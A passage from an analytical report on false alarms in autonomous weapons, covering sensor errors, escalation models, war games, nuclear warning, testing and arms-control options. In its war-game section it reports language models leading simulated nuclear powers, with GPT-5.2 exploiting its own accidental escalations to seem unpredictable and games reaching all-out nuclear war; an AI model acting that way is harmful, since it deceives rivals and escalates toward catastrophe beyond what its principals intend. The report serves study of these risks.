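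This is a strong case, but it depends on the rules that people give the machine. Aegis tracked the airliner as an unknown aircraft, assumed to be an enemy, that was closing on the ship. A rule to fire at any such aircraft within ten miles would have killed the same 290 people without any panic, while a rule that also required the aircraft to be descending would have spared them. Holding fire is also a design choice. The drones in Altmann and Sauer's example have no crews either, but their owners might still program them to strike first.

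### Errors that repeat in every copy

Suppose 200 guard posts along a coast face the same confusing sunset every evening. At each post the crew has a 1 per cent chance of firing in error, independently of the others. Together the crews average two wrong shots an evening, and they fire ten or more on fewer than one evening in 20,000. Software doing the same job misreads one sunset in 500, but when it does, all 200 posts fire. It averages 0.4 wrong shots an evening, a fifth of the crews' average, but those shots come in volleys of 200, about once every 16 months.

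The software has the better average, but whether it is the right choice depends on how the other side would respond to two stray shots and to 200.

Speed makes the volley harder to stop. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that in tightly coupled systems, where one part's failure immediately affects the next, things can happen too quickly for operators to respond. It argues that teaming people with machines would not by itself prevent such accidents. If each post fires every two seconds and a supervisor needs ten seconds to notice and press stop, the 200 posts will have fired about 1,000 times.

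However, assuming that people err independently favors human crews too much, because they share training, intelligence warnings and display designs. On Vincennes, one confident person influenced a whole room. Software also has an advantage after the first accident, because engineers can correct every copy with one update, while retraining 200 crews takes months. But the engineers must find the fault first, and the update may introduce another.

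### What data would settle it

Nobody has published a fair comparison of people and machines at this task. Accident reports can't provide one because they describe mistaken shots and leave out the thousands of times a crew or a program correctly held fire.

A navy could produce the data by extending the test suggested earlier for glare, dust and snow, in which crews and software judge the same recordings. It would add recordings of real attacks, airliners, friendly jets and known false signals, and test crews and software together as well as separately. The crews would need their real consoles, a second task, and some sessions at the end of a long watch. For each arrangement, testers would count wrong shots, missed attacks and correct refusals. They would also count how many crews, and how many differently trained versions of the software, failed on the same recording. That count would replace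 the guess about independence in the sunset example.

Errors in such a test have to be as rare as they are in service, or the crews will be more suspicious than usual. One way to do this is to insert a false track into ordinary exercises a few times a month, with no live ammunition and no warning. If the crews catch 29 such errors in a row, the navy can be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 90 per cent of errors of that kind. To show with the same confidence that they catch at least 99 per cent, they would need to catch about 300 in a row.

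The testers should also measure how long a supervisor takes to stop the system after its first wrong shot, and how many more shots it fires in that time. The most useful evidence from the two losses of 2026 would be the shooters' cockpit recordings. These could show whether the shooters sent an IFF query, how the display labeled the target, and whether the label came from software or from another person.

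## Trace what follows a false alarm: from one shot to a counterattack

The losses over Kuwait and near Hormuz in 2026 did not escalate beyond the first mistake, and no public report mentions anyone firing back. Most mistaken shots probably end this way. For one to start a fight, several other things have to go wrong, and an assessor can check each of them.

### Five outcomes, from a wasted shot to retaliation

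| Outcome | What it takes to get there | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A wasted interceptor | The weapon treats the false alarm as a target and fires | The crew, if it has time |
| A hit on a friendly or civilian aircraft | A real aircraft is in the way, or is itself the object that the software misclassified | The crew, if it can identify the aircraft |
| Automatic return fire at a supposed source | The system calculates where the attack came from and may fire there without approval | Nobody, unless return fire needs its own approval |
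| An exchange between two automated forces | The other side's weapons detect the shot, survive it, and may also fire back without approval | Commanders on either side, if they can switch their weapons off fast enough |
| Retaliation by a government | Leaders learn of the attack, think it was deliberate or feel they must answer it, and accept the risk | The leaders themselves |

The outcomes don't have to come in this order. A government can retaliate for one lost airliner without any exchange of fire between machines, and two groups of drones can destroy each other over empty sea before any minister hears of it.

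Sun glint explains only the first shot. Once a weapon has fired at a real launcher, the other side's sensors detect a real attack, and its software correctly classifies it as one. Better sensors on that side make a response more likely. From then on, the rules for returning fire matter more than the quality of either side's sensors.

Suppose each of the four transitions in the table has a one-in-ten chance. One wasted shot in 10,000 would then lead to retaliation. In a crisis, forces move closer together, commanders relax their approval rules, and leaders expect an attack, so all four chances may rise together. If each rises to one in two, one wasted shot in 16 would lead to retaliation. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a long peacetime record of harmless false shots is weak evidence about a crisis.

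### The argument for runaway escalation

Altmann and Sauer argue that a false alarm could set off an exchange of fire that neither side wanted. Their argument has four premises: the weapons are too fast for people to control, a side that waits may lose its weapons, nobody can test in advance how the two sides' weapons will interact, and nobody has authority over both sides.

Speed gives each side a reason to remove its operators. A remotely controlled drone has to wait for commands, so an autonomous drone can beat it. People would keep only the decisions that can wait for a few seconds of communication delay and a few minutes of thought. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines but might have to reconsider if a rival did. Large numbers of ships and aircraft can create the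 same pressure. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a war game about Taiwan in which a naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI hub that could run the defences of every ship in the region, because there were too many ships and aircraft for commanders to follow.

This premise is convincing for interception and evasion, but less so for counterattack. A drone needs no approval to dodge a supposed rocket, and if the rocket was only a glint, dodging it kills nobody. Altmann and Sauer list evasion among the software's options. A military can therefore let its weapons move at machine speed and still require a person to approve return fire.

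The pressure to use weapons before losing them depends on how many would survive a first strike. If an attack would destroy 90 of a side's 100 drones, waiting risks losing almost the whole force. If it would destroy 20, the side can find out what happened and still have 80 left. Altmann and Sauer expect many autonomous weapons to be cheap and disposable, which should make their owners more willing to lose a few. But they also expect swarms to be hard to defend against, which gives an advantage to whichever side attacks first.

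Neither side can test the whole exchange without the other's code, but each can measure how its own weapons respond to a wide range of simulated opponents and limit those responses.

The fourth premise is that the shooting is hard to stop once it starts. Moscow and Washington set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but a phone call is too slow for an exchange that lasts 30 seconds, and no outside body can order both sides' weapons to stop. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) adds that people who lose control of escalation may find it much harder to end the war.

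Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons. If only one side has them, its false alarm can still kill people, but the other side has no program to respond.

### The stock-market crash and the $23.7 million textbook

Altmann and Sauer cite two civilian cases to argue that runaway interactions are more than a theoretical worry. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million within weeks. One seller eventually stepped in, and nobody had bought the book.

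This can happen without a fault in either program. Suppose one program always charges 99 per cent of its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, and the rival always charges 125 per cent of the first program's price. Each rule might make sense by itself, but together they multiply the price by about 1.24 each round, and a $100 book passes $23 million after about 58 rounds.

The textbook price spiral is a good analogy for two weapon programs whose designers never saw each other's rules. It poorly represents the damage, since a price can rise without limit but a drone runs out of ammunition. It also fits badly with the premise about authority, because one seller could end the spiral without a regulator.

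The other case is the New York "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which stock indices and the shares of important companies collapsed. Computerised high-frequency trading played an essential role. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast, prevented a further fall. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that smaller crashes and interventions still happened daily.

Here, too, rival programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. But the exchanges could halt all trading at once, and they later cancelled many of the most extreme trades, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone. Regulators also had records of every trade and smaller crashes to learn from, while armies have no comparable record of encounters between autonomous weapons.

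In one way the crash makes the danger look worse than it is, because weapons have to cross physical distances. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover a kilometre, which is a very long time in electronic trading. Fears of "flash wars", a term from the literature that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* cites, apply best to weapons that are already very close together or that fire fast missiles. The two cases prove that sensible programs can interact to produce a runaway result, but they don't indicate how often weapons would do so.

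### A model of chained responses

The question becomes clearer with a simple model. It is only an illustration, because nobody has published a measurement of its main quantity for real weapons. Suppose each wrongful attack provokes R more attacks on average. The first attack leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on:

expected total = 1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R), if R is less than 1

If the number of responses to each attack follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counting independent events, the model also gives the chance that a chain never dies out:

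| R | Expected total of attacks | Chains that end with the first attack | Chains that never die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 0% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 33% | 18% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 22% | 58% |

The important boundary is at R = 1. Below it, every chain ends by itself. At R = 0.9, more than half of the chains end by the second attack, but a few very long ones raise the average to ten attacks. Above 1, a chain may grow until something outside the model stops it, such as a commander or a lack of ammunition. Even at R = 1.5, more than a fifth of chains end after the first attack, so one incident that does not escalate is weak evidence that R is low.

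In the earlier example of a ten-day crisis, two forces of 100 weapons produced about four false alarms, even with a second sensor. If each alarm led to an attack and R was 0.5, there would be eight attacks on average. If R was 1.5, the chance that all four chains of attacks died out would be about 3 per cent.

The faster the systems respond, the further a chain gets before a person can act. If each round of responses takes two seconds and each attack triggers an average of 1.5 more (R = 1.5), there are on average 21 attacks in the first ten seconds and 171 in the first twenty. At R = 0.5, the average is just under two after ten seconds and hardly rises after that. A fast stop button is therefore essential when R is above 1, but it would prevent few attacks at lower values.

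The model treats both sides as identical, but suppose each attack by side B provokes an average of *a* attacks by side A, and each attack by side A provokes an average of *b* attacks by side B. A chain can then grow without limit only if *a* × *b* is greater than 1, the same condition that made the textbook's price climb. If A sets its weapons so that *a* is 0.2, the chain dies out even if *b* is 3, after an average of ten attacks if A made the first mistake. If A's weapons never return fire automatically, the average falls to four: A's mistake and three responses by B.

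One side can therefore prevent a runaway exchange without the other's agreement or access to its code, which weakens the premises about testing and authority. But to do this, A has to absorb attacks it could have answered at once, and a government that expects to lose most of its force in those few seconds may refuse.

### Design choices that change R

R is roughly the number of opposing weapons that detect an attack, multiplied by the chance that each one fires back. With ten weapons in range and a 15 per cent chance for each, R is 1.5. If the two sides keep far enough apart that only five weapons are in range, R falls to 0.75 and the expected total is four. If all ten stay in range but a person must approve return fire and refuses four times out of five, R falls to 0.3 and the expected total is 1.4.

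Data links can raise R. A swarm that shares every alarm may fire all its weapons after one attack on one drone, whereas unlinked drones might produce only one response. Sharing alarms can also lower R if the drones that detected no rocket can overrule the one that did.

R is also lower if the weapons intercept missiles automatically but do not return fire, because an interceptor hitting a missile in the air gives the other side little to respond to. A limit on automatic shots helps even if R starts high. If each weapon may return fire once and then needs approval, the chain runs out of automatic responses.

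R also changes during a crisis, because crews can change the settings. A safety case should state R for the mode commanders would choose and the distance forces would keep on the most tense day of a crisis.

A defence ministry could estimate its own side's share of R by running its control software against simulated opponents, including a copy of the same software, inserting false alarms, and counting the responses to each attack. The estimate would be only as accurate as the simulation, but if the value were well above 1, the ministry would find out before its weapons encountered a rival's.

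### War games with automated forces

In the best-known early wargame on the subject, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also switched their systems between levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This makes a human check a less reliable safeguard, because commanders may remove it at the most dangerous moment to look determined.

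RAND calls its report exploratory, and the findings come from one war game. The game is decent evidence that people would use autonomy settings as signals, but weaker evidence about how real machines would respond to each other, because somebody has to decide how the simulated machines in any such game behave.

Later games put language models in the place of national leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear-level choice with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side whose choice was replaced was told that it was an accident.

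Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Opponents could not tell them from deliberate moves, and some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time, and no model made a concession in any game.

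The rules of the game favour this result. The side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gains enough territory wins. A model that paused to find out whether an attack was an accident would usually lose territory. GPT-5.2 also escalated further when games had a deadline. Its median peak, on a scale that ended at 1,000, was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. A deadline resembles the pressure to use weapons before losing them, so this lends some support to Altmann and Sauer, at least for that model.

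League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They placed two AI-run nuclear states in a border crisis. The players set their own aims, described their moves freely, and found ways to avoid war. They did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when that side was explicitly instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms.

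League and Dawson suspect that a game's goals cause escalation more than the models do. They had only a few runs of each version, and their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. They estimate that a few hundred runs of one model would be enough to find out. The possibility is already worth taking seriously for weapons, because software that has to protect its own force at all costs has the kind of goal they suspect causes escalation.

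Language models can also be less aggressive than people. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a game about the Taiwan Strait, the human team consistently escalated, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

Models are also a poor check on an alarm because their advice can change when the same question is repeated. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and asked every question five times. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of their answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

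Jensen and colleagues used a multiple-choice format that left out asking for more information, the option that matters most after a false alarm. They also had no human answers for comparison, and they point out that their results apply only to the versions they tested.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract games between language models offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. That criticism is fair, and the games also differ from the sun-glint example. The models play presidents who make one choice per turn, while a drone's software chooses from a short list of actions in a split second. None of the games tested one real fire-control program against another, so the central step in the argument for runaway escalation remains almost untested.

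### The case against runaway escalation

Sceptics can argue that history offers no clear case of a war that began by accident. Leaders have also tolerated serious mistakes, and a government that does not want a war can usually find a reason to accept an apology. Iran did not start a wider war with the United States after the Vincennes shot down an airliner, and the United States did not attack Iraq after Iraqi missiles hit the Stark.

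Horowitz, a senior Pentagon official for emerging military technology from 2022 to 2024, sets out both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He writes that many predictions of danger assume that states will act against their own interests. Militaries want their systems to work and want control over their most destructive weapons, and leaders dislike limiting their own options. These are good reasons to expect states not to hand over decisions to unreliable software.

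Machine speed also matters only when leaders have little time to decide. They can take days to decide how to answer a shootdown, and faster drones do not change that. In missile warning, faster software could give leaders more time. If it recognises a launch in one minute where analysts needed three, leaders with 15 minutes of warning have 14 left instead of 12. Horowitz thinks this extra time could reduce the pressure for a hasty decision.

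He also gives the opposite argument, that if AI makes conventional war so fast that a country fears losing before its leaders can react, the country may adopt riskier nuclear procedures, such as launching on warning or giving commanders authority in advance. Because militaries have so little experience with AI in this area, he doubts that anyone can yet choose between the two views based on evidence.

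Horowitz argues that the danger depends on timing. People tend to trust a new technology too much, may trust it too little after some failures, and with experience come to trust it as much as its performance warrants. The risk is greatest when enthusiasm is high enough that militaries deploy a system before its reliability problems are solved. In missile warning, slightly too much distrust may be useful because it makes operators look for errors.

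The sceptics are more convincing about the last step, from an exchange of fire to a government's decision, than about the steps before it. Past incidents that did not lead to war happened when people made nearly all the decisions to return fire, so they cannot show what happens when software makes them. The US military wanted systems that work, but it still fielded Patriot with a known classification fault and sent Gettysburg to sea with a defective IFF. Cheap drones will probably get less testing than either.

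An automated exchange can also change the decision leaders face by making the first shot harder to explain as a mistake. Leaders can easily describe a single shot that hits one aircraft as an error. After 171 attacks in 20 seconds, both sides have lost many people or a lot of equipment, and the first shot may be hard to find in the logs.

### Nuclear warning and command

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and that the danger will probably come from arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. False data can cause such a miscalculation by misleading a person who has full authority to refuse to launch.

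Much of the processing before a human decision is already automatic. According to Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, if sensors detected a launch over the Korean Peninsula, the warning would probably pass through automated processing and software that combines data from several sensors, and through data links and command networks, before it reached anyone who could make a decision. Each layer speeds up the warning and adds a place where a fault or an attacker could alter it.

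Engineers would have to train a machine-learning warning system on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no dataset of real ones, and Horowitz expects this to increase the risk of errors. Confidence in the software might also lead a state to employ fewer watch officers, or lead those officers to accept what it reports. Officers who see only the combined output of several sensors would not see the underlying data as directly as Petrov did.

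Automating the delivery of an order is different from automating the decision. The American Emergency Action Message system sends a launch order automatically, but only after a person activates it. The Soviet Perimeter system went further. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Horowitz notes that people disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

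North Korea has a newer arrangement with a similar purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Missiles, Preemption, and the Risk of Nuclear War on the Korean Peninsula* explains that, under a September 2022 law, damage to the nuclear command system or the leader's death could prompt an "automatic and immediate" nuclear attack. "Automatic" may mean standing orders rather than a machine, since launch authority could pass to military commanders. In either case, the dangerous false alarm could come from mistaking a broken communications link during a conventional battle for the destruction of the command system, without any sensor reporting a missile.

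A drone exchange could actually cause that kind of damage. Altmann and Sauer warn that swarms could attack antennas, sensors and command systems that nuclear forces depend on. If an antenna serves both conventional and nuclear forces, automatic return fire against it may look like the start of a nuclear strike. This is the most plausible way for a glint to lead to a nuclear crisis, but every step in the table would still have to go wrong, and leaders would have to assume the worst about the damage.

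Horowitz expects states that are confident they could retaliate after a first strike to take fewer risks with AI, because they can wait. States that fear losing their weapons or their leaders at once, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, have more reason to automate. Autocratic leaders may also want fewer people between themselves and a launch, since any of them could disobey.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not North Korea or Israel. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in November 2024. These statements are useful, but most of the risk from false data arises before the decision they cover.

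The American policy of 2022 is broader. It promises a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, and "informing" should include missile warning. How the Pentagon applies this is less clear. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how AI should be part of nuclear command and communications. A state that promises only human control of the launch decision could keep that promise and still give its leaders an alarm that nobody had checked against the raw data.

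## Decide what the weapon may do on its own: limits, tests and rules

Some errors will remain that nobody foresaw, however well a team lists false signals and tests the software. Limiting what the weapon may do without a person's approval reduces the harm from these errors too, because the limit applies whatever the cause. For example, a gun that cannot fire back at a launcher will not hit one by mistake, whether the false alarm came from sunlight, a clock fault or a mislabelled jet.

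### Five limits and what they cost

Commanders can restrict automatic fire to an area, to certain hours and to certain kinds of target. These limits prevent mistaken fire at anything outside them, such as a bus on a road the weapon was never meant to watch, but they don't stop the weapon from firing at a missile its sensors falsely detect inside the area. The permitted area also has to be smaller than the weapon's range, because rounds that miss keep going. An enemy can get around the limits by attacking from outside the area or outside the permitted hours. For example, if a gun ignores a strip of sea around the setting sun, an attacker can use an almanac to work out when to approach from that direction.

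Commanders can also let the weapon intercept incoming missiles by itself but leave return fire to people. A false alarm then cannot lead directly to an attack on someone who did nothing. But waiting for approval gives the enemy time to keep firing. If a launcher fires a rocket every five seconds and an officer needs 30 seconds to approve a strike on it, the launcher can fire six more rockets. If the base's guns stop nine in ten, an average of 0.6 gets through. In a long battle, officers can shorten the delay by approving strikes on particular launchers in advance, once people have identified them.

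Requiring a different kind of sensor to confirm each alarm filters out errors that only one kind makes, such as mistaking glint for a threat in an infrared camera. In the earlier example, which assumed that the sensors' errors were independent, this raised the share of alarms that were real from 9 to 90 per cent, but the system then missed 6 per cent of attacks instead of 1. Waiting for the second sensor also takes time, which a vehicle's grenade defence does not have.

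Holding fire when data are stale prevents shots at old positions and at tracks that have lost a friendly label. The designer can work out the oldest acceptable data from the speed of the object:

maximum age = largest tolerable error in position ÷ speed

If the weapon can tolerate an error of 500 metres, the data can be at most two seconds old for a jet flying at 250 metres a second and ten seconds old for a drone flying at 50. An enemy can exploit this rule by jamming the data link, which stops the weapon from firing. The rule therefore suits shots that depend on another unit's data better than the interception of a missile that the weapon's own radar is tracking. The software also has to record whether a radar searched and found nothing or did not search at all, so that a broken radar is not mistaken for an empty sky.

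A cap on shots makes the weapon stop after a set number until a person has reviewed what it fired at. This limits repeated errors, but a cap on each weapon does little for a large force. If all 200 guard posts in the earlier sunset example misread the same light, a cap of four shots each still permits 800 shots. A cap for the whole coast would need working data links, or a plan that lets only a few posts use automatic fire at any time. An attacker can also use up a cap with cheap decoys. With a cap of six shots and two shots per target, the gun cannot fire at a fourth drone until a person has finished the review. If the review takes 20 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres a second gets a kilometre closer, which a base can perhaps accept, but a missile flying at 300 metres a second gets six kilometres closer.

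Of the five, the limit on return fire seems to have the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. It restricts the shot most likely to start a conflict without weakening the defence against the incoming missile.

### A flash at sunset over water

A hypothetical base on a west-facing coast has an infrared warning sensor on a 30-metre mast, a radar, an automatic gun that can hit rockets within 1.5 kilometres, and a missile that can reach a launcher at sea. One evening in late September, as the sun touches the horizon, the infrared sensor detects a flash six kilometres out. The software labels it a rocket launch. A rival state's patrol boat has stopped at about the same place.

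The geometry is consistent with reflected sunlight, because with the sun 0.3 degrees above the horizon, calm water would reflect it towards the mast from about that distance. It is also consistent with a rocket fired from the boat. A rocket flying at 300 metres a second would come within the gun's range after 15 seconds and hit the base after 20. The radar can search that direction in about three seconds, so there is time to get the result before the gun has to fire.

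The radar will certainly detect the boat. If the rule requires only that a second sensor detect an object in the same place, that detection will wrongly count as confirmation that the glint is a rocket. The rule has to require evidence of a rocket, such as an object approaching at hundreds of metres a second.

| Limits in force | If the flash is sunlight | If the flash is a rocket |
|---|---|---|
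| None | The gun fires at nothing, and the missile hits a boat that did not attack | The gun engages the rocket, and the missile hits the boat |
| Return fire needs approval | The gun fires at nothing, and an officer decides about the boat | The gun engages the rocket, and an officer decides about the boat |
| Radar must detect a fast, approaching object | Nothing fires | The gun and the missile both fire, a few seconds later |
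| Radar confirmation, and approval for return fire | Nothing fires | The gun engages the rocket, and an officer decides about the boat |
| The same, but the radar data are 40 seconds old | Nothing fires, and the crew gets an alert | The rocket gets through unless the crew releases the gun in time |
| The same, but the gun may fire one burst without radar | The gun fires one burst at nothing, then waits for a person | The gun has one chance to stop the rocket |
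| No automatic fire towards the setting sun | Nothing fires, and the crew gets an alert | Only the crew can fire the gun, with less than 15 seconds to decide |

The best normal setting requires radar confirmation and approval for return fire. When the radar fails, a single burst is a reasonable exception if the water within the gun's range is clear. The missile should need approval in both cases. The single sensor in the earlier arithmetic gave about ten false alarms for each true one. If a boat were present at every alarm, automatic return fire based on that sensor alone would hit about ten innocent boats for each one that had fired.

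These settings would not protect a friendly jet coming home low over the water, because both sensors would correctly detect something hot, fast and approaching. The jet needs a return corridor closed to automatic fire and a working IFF system. If the gun fires at nothing, the boat's crew will see tracer coming from the shore, so somebody at the base should have a radio message ready.

A test team can check every row of the table by replaying recordings of glints, rockets, boats and jets with the gun unloaded and confirming that the base responds as predicted.

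### What the American rules require before use

The Pentagon had not released its revised directive on autonomous weapons by late September 2026, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), although the 90-day deadline had passed early that month. No new text appears to have become public since, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the American rules, but it is worth checking for a replacement before relying on it.

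That version requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its communications must not choose new targets by itself. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. These rules are a general version of the limits on place, time and stale data.

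The rules do not specify how many hours of testing are enough or which sun angles the tests must cover. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior officials' review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need, and almost any need can look urgent in a war.

The White House memorandum that ordered the revision also calls for "rigorous" testing and defines two qualities that weapons testers often confuse. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, while robustness means maintaining a level of performance under varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. Testing a detector trained in clear weather against glare measures its robustness, and a weapon can be highly reliable without being very robust. The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods for review, and it includes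 plans for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

Other decisions make less testing likely. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The push for speed is strongest in counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a task-force spokesperson who said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". Slow purchasing does get people killed when drones are hitting bases. But a safety case should show whether an office saved time by cutting paperwork or by cutting trials, such as the only month of trials with a low sun.

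### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy.

A lawyer can review the weapon properly only with the test results. If its detector mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle one time in ten, whether the weapon is lawful may depend on where it flies. The lawyer can approve it for a front line that civilians have left and forbid it in a town, or approve it only by day. The review then sets binding limits, which are much more useful than a single yes or no.

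Few states are known to have a regular review procedure. Article 36 does not require them to publish their reviews or use an independent reviewer, and it sets no standard for evidence. Reviews also normally consider only a weapon's expected use, so a state could comply fully and still field a gun with a fault that nobody expected, such as misreading sunsets.

It is less clear whether a software update creates a "new" weapon. The Red Cross's guide to legal reviews of new weapons covers changes that alter a weapon's function. By that test, an update that adds a category of target should go back to the lawyers, but one that corrects the clock should not. A retrained classifier is harder to judge because it may have the same list of targets but mistake different objects for them. It makes sense to send the lawyer the new error rates and reopen the review if they have got worse in any condition.

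### Retesting after updates, and keeping the recordings

The 2023 directive requires a regression test after a change, to check that existing safety features still work. It also requires more testing for any new operating state, including one produced by machine learning. A regression test would have been appropriate for the Patriot battery at Dhahran, where a correction to some parts of the program made the clock error harmful.

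Frequent updates make the requirement hard to meet. If a manufacturer updates a counter-drone gun every week, 100 guns running day and night collect 16,800 hours before the next version arrives. If no errors occur in that time, the team can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below one per 5,600 hours, or one every 56 hours across the 100 guns. It can help to replay old recordings through the new version, or to run it alongside the old one without control of the gun and examine every case in which the two disagree. It helps most to separate the updates, so that the manufacturer can change the screen layout every week but the firing logic only twice a year.

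An investigator needs the raw sensor data from before and after each shot, the tracks and their ages, the labels and scores, the software version, the mode, and a record of everything the crew pressed, all timed by a common clock. A ship or a base can easily store this. A one-megapixel camera taking 48 frames a second at two bytes a pixel produces less than 12 gigabytes in two minutes, which fits on a cheap memory card. An attack drone's own records rarely survive, but its owner can at least keep the version number, the settings and the last data received.

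The recorder should also keep alarms that the weapon rejected and shots that the crew refused. An air force will learn faster from these cases and accidents together than from accidents alone. Commanders have reason to be wary, because an enemy could use these records to learn how to fool the sensor, but encrypting them is better than keeping no record.

### Ban, regulation, delay or agreement between rivals

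ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The case for it is strong because the right to attack a person can depend on whether they are surrendering, badly wounded, or carrying a spade rather than a weapon, and a sharper thermal image may not settle any of these questions. Soldiers also get this wrong, but they can shout a warning and wait. A ban on the whole category would also mean that governments don't have to agree on what rate of mistaken civilian deaths is tolerable.

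This ban would prevent deaths caused by a machine misclassifying people as targets. It would not cover the base at sunset, because the missile there is aimed at a boat, even though the boat has a crew. A broader ban on weapons without meaningful human control could cover the base, but only if switching on the automatic mode that morning did not count as control.

Verification is the main weakness of both bans, because the same drone can run with or without a human approval step. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Altmann proposed a partial remedy. A state would record each attack, take a digital fingerprint of the record, and give only the fingerprint to a treaty body. If an attack looked suspicious, the body could ask for the record and check whether anyone had altered it. The check would not reveal an attack that the state never recorded.

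Governments that prefer regulation can point out that engineers and trainers could have fixed the faults behind the accidents, including Patriot's broad missile profile and the IFF defect on USS Gettysburg, without a treaty. A badly drafted ban could also take away guns that stop missiles faster than a person can react, and software that might make fewer mistakes than a frightened crew. The United States has deliberately kept its requirement of "appropriate" human judgement flexible. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates.

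Regulation deals with sensor error more directly than a ban, because it can require testing of how often a weapon falsely reports a rocket at sunset. But this works only if the tests are run at sunset, and the military that wants the weapon usually decides the test conditions. Other states cannot check the tests or the weapon's settings. A rival might watch a flawless demonstration and still have no way to know whether the drones at its border run the same software.

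A law could also set a minimum decision time, such as five minutes between an alarm and any attack on another state's people or equipment, with interception exempt. This would work even if nobody knew the cause of an error. A glint from a fixed window stays visible to a fixed camera for about two minutes, so a five-minute delay would outlast most glints. The earlier model of chained responses, with R at 1.5 and a response every two seconds, produced 171 attacks in the first 20 seconds. With five minutes between responses, the same chain averages 2.5 attacks by the end of the first five minutes, and people on both sides could be talking by then.

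Compliance would be easier to observe than under a ban, because a state can time the return fire it receives without seeing the other side's code. If that fire arrives two seconds after a stray shot, the other side broke the rule, though it could still claim that it had planned the attack earlier. The greater difficulty is getting a state to agree if it expects to lose most of its force in the first minute of an attack.

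Rivals can instead agree to report and explain incidents, as Washington and Moscow did in the Cold War. Under a 1971 agreement, each had to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks between the two navies, whose officers then met every year to review incidents. Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous weapons in 2021. Neither side would have to give up a weapon or reveal its software, and both would benefit if a mistake did not escalate.

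An incident agreement could help leaders decide what to do an hour after the first false alarm, but it would not stop that alarm or a fast exchange of fire. A recording that shows the flash exactly on the sun's bearing is much better evidence of an error than an apology. The other side can easily check whether a report arrived but not whether it is honest, because a state could describe a deliberate attack as a glitch. The other side also has to be willing to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

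For the base at sunset, requiring approval for return fire and having a working incident agreement would probably help the most, and both could be put in place without waiting for a worldwide treaty.

### The talks at the end of 2026

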